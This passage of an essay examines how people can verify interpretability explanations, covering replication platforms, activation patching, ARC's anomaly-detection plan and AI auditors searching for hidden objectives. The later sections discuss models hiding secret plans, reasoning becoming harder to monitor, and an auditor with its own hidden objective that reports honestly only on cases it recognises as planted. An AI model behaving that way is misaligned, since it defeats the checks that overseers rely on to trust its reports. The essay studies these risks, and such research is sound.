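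Merry and colleagues call a claim "verifiable" if there is a method of determining its accuracy that the intended audience accepts as adequate. This definition fits the example of the patient poorly. If she is the audience, she has to accept clinical trials as a method, though she can't run one or judge one well. She is depending on a reliable source, and all the conditions on reliable sources apply. The definition also allows an audience to accept a poor method, such as taking the manufacturer's word. Merry and colleagues compare the situation to peer review, which works because each field has settled standards and applies them consistently.

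Splitting the two does the patient little harm, because she needs only the pharmacologist's verdict. But CK has to decide whether to object, and on what grounds, before any authority looks at her case, so an explanation whose evidence goes only to the authority is of limited use to her. It helps her only if the authority examines that evidence.

### Who reviews the evidence

Interpretability doesn't yet have the settled standards of pharmacology. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found both partly right, but the experiments had been too different to compare directly. Someone who read only one of the first two studies would have had a credible explanation and no sign that anything was wrong with it.

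Small choices of method can produce such conflicts. In activation patching, researchers copy one component's activation from a run on a normal prompt into a run on an altered prompt, and measure how much of the normal behaviour returns. The ranking of components can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose one component raises the log-odds of the right answer (the logarithm of its odds) by 2 on a prompt where that answer had a probability of 50%, and another raises them by 3 on a prompt where it already had a probability of 95%. The second component has the larger effect in log-odds, but the first has the larger effect in probability, because it raises the probability to 88% while the second adds less than five percentage points.

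Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers would post replications, failed replications, criticisms and partial results at any time after publication. Much of this is now in chat servers and forum threads, where outsiders seldom find it. Reviewers would gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if an experiment later failed, readers could see at once which other claims it affected.

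This would help an observer who can't repeat an experiment but can see whether anyone else has. It is only a proposal, and it needs many people to do unpaid checking. They could repeat experiments only on models whose internals they can access, which excludes most leading commercial ones. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, and say nobody should trust such a system until people have tested it in practice.

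### Explanations for an algorithm

An explanation that only a computer uses can be as long as the network it explains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for explanations of this kind. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC aims to verify that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using a mathematical explanation instead of one in ordinary language.

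ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The owner sees the same picture in both cases. In outline, ARC's idea is as follows:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond is known to be safe.
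2. Have an algorithm find an explanation of why the model predicts a picture of the diamond in those cases.
3. For each new prediction, have the algorithm test whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. Raise an alarm if it does not.

The owner never reads the explanation. All she has to judge is whether the alarm works.

A former ARC researcher writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC judges its explanations by two tasks, raising alarms like this and estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a harmful output requires three conditions at once, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, the output occurs once in a billion inputs. An algorithm given the three conditions could estimate how often each one holds with 100,000 samples, whereas waiting for the harmful output would take billions.

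The estimate would be badly wrong if the conditions tended to occur together, so a good explanation has to include any such connection. This is less demanding than the worst-case proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote with ARC's support, because ARC's estimates would treat errors as unrelated unless there was a reason to think otherwise. The estimates would therefore come without a guarantee.

She could check such an algorithm by comparing its estimates with actual frequencies for common behaviours. That alone would be weak evidence of its accuracy on rare ones, for the same reason that a clean record on short proofs is weak evidence of reliability on long ones. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives ARC's current goal as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. If ARC achieved this, the user could rely on the method without judging each explanation, much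 as mathematicians rely on a proof assistant.

ARC is a long way from this. Christiano points out that the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems is to run it, because nobody can predict the rate by analysing the network. *Returning to ARC* describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which for a neural network means training the network. He gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the plan fails, ARC may well know within six to twelve months.

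A critic in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an algorithm that looks for explanations of a model's good performance has no obvious reason to cover a secret plan that doesn't affect performance, a difficulty the diamond example hides. If the algorithm also tries to explain everything else, it will have to cover countless irrelevant details. Someone who had since rejoined ARC replied there that ARC's answers to most of these questions were much clearer and bolder in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps no more comforting. Those answers still concern how the plan should work, and Christiano's own odds show how uncertain he thinks the main step is.

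### AI systems as auditors

A person can also have another AI system do the checking, as Anthropic's researchers did in their auditing game. Barbiero and colleagues allow the user of an explanation to be an AI, and a user that can test a thousand conditions in a second can still check a rule that long.

The person who receives the auditor's report can decide whether to believe it much more easily when the auditor has found something. If the auditor reports a hidden objective, it can supply a prompt that brings the objective out, and the person can run the model on that prompt. But people who want assurance mostly want a report that there is nothing to find, and the auditor can't supply a prompt that shows a hidden objective is absent.

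Even a positive finding may be hard to judge. Christiano expects that at some point people who rely on AI advice they can't trust will fail to recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI points it out. They couldn't then tell a real warning from a false alarm. A better auditor doesn't help much if the material it reads becomes less informative, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

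People can measure an auditor's reliability by testing it on models in which they have planted objectives. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announces an open replication of a model from one of its auditing games, which outsiders can use for such tests. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of planted objectives and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. If 10% of models have a hidden objective, a clean report lowers the chance that a given model has one to about 2.3%.

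That figure applies to objectives that arise by accident only if they are as easy to find as planted ones. They may not be, since the weak models that Roytburg and colleagues tested caught inserted errors much more often than genuine ones. The figure also holds only if the auditor is trying. An auditor with a hidden objective of its own could, like any selective source, be honest only about the planted cases, so its testers have to make sure it can't tell which cases are planted.
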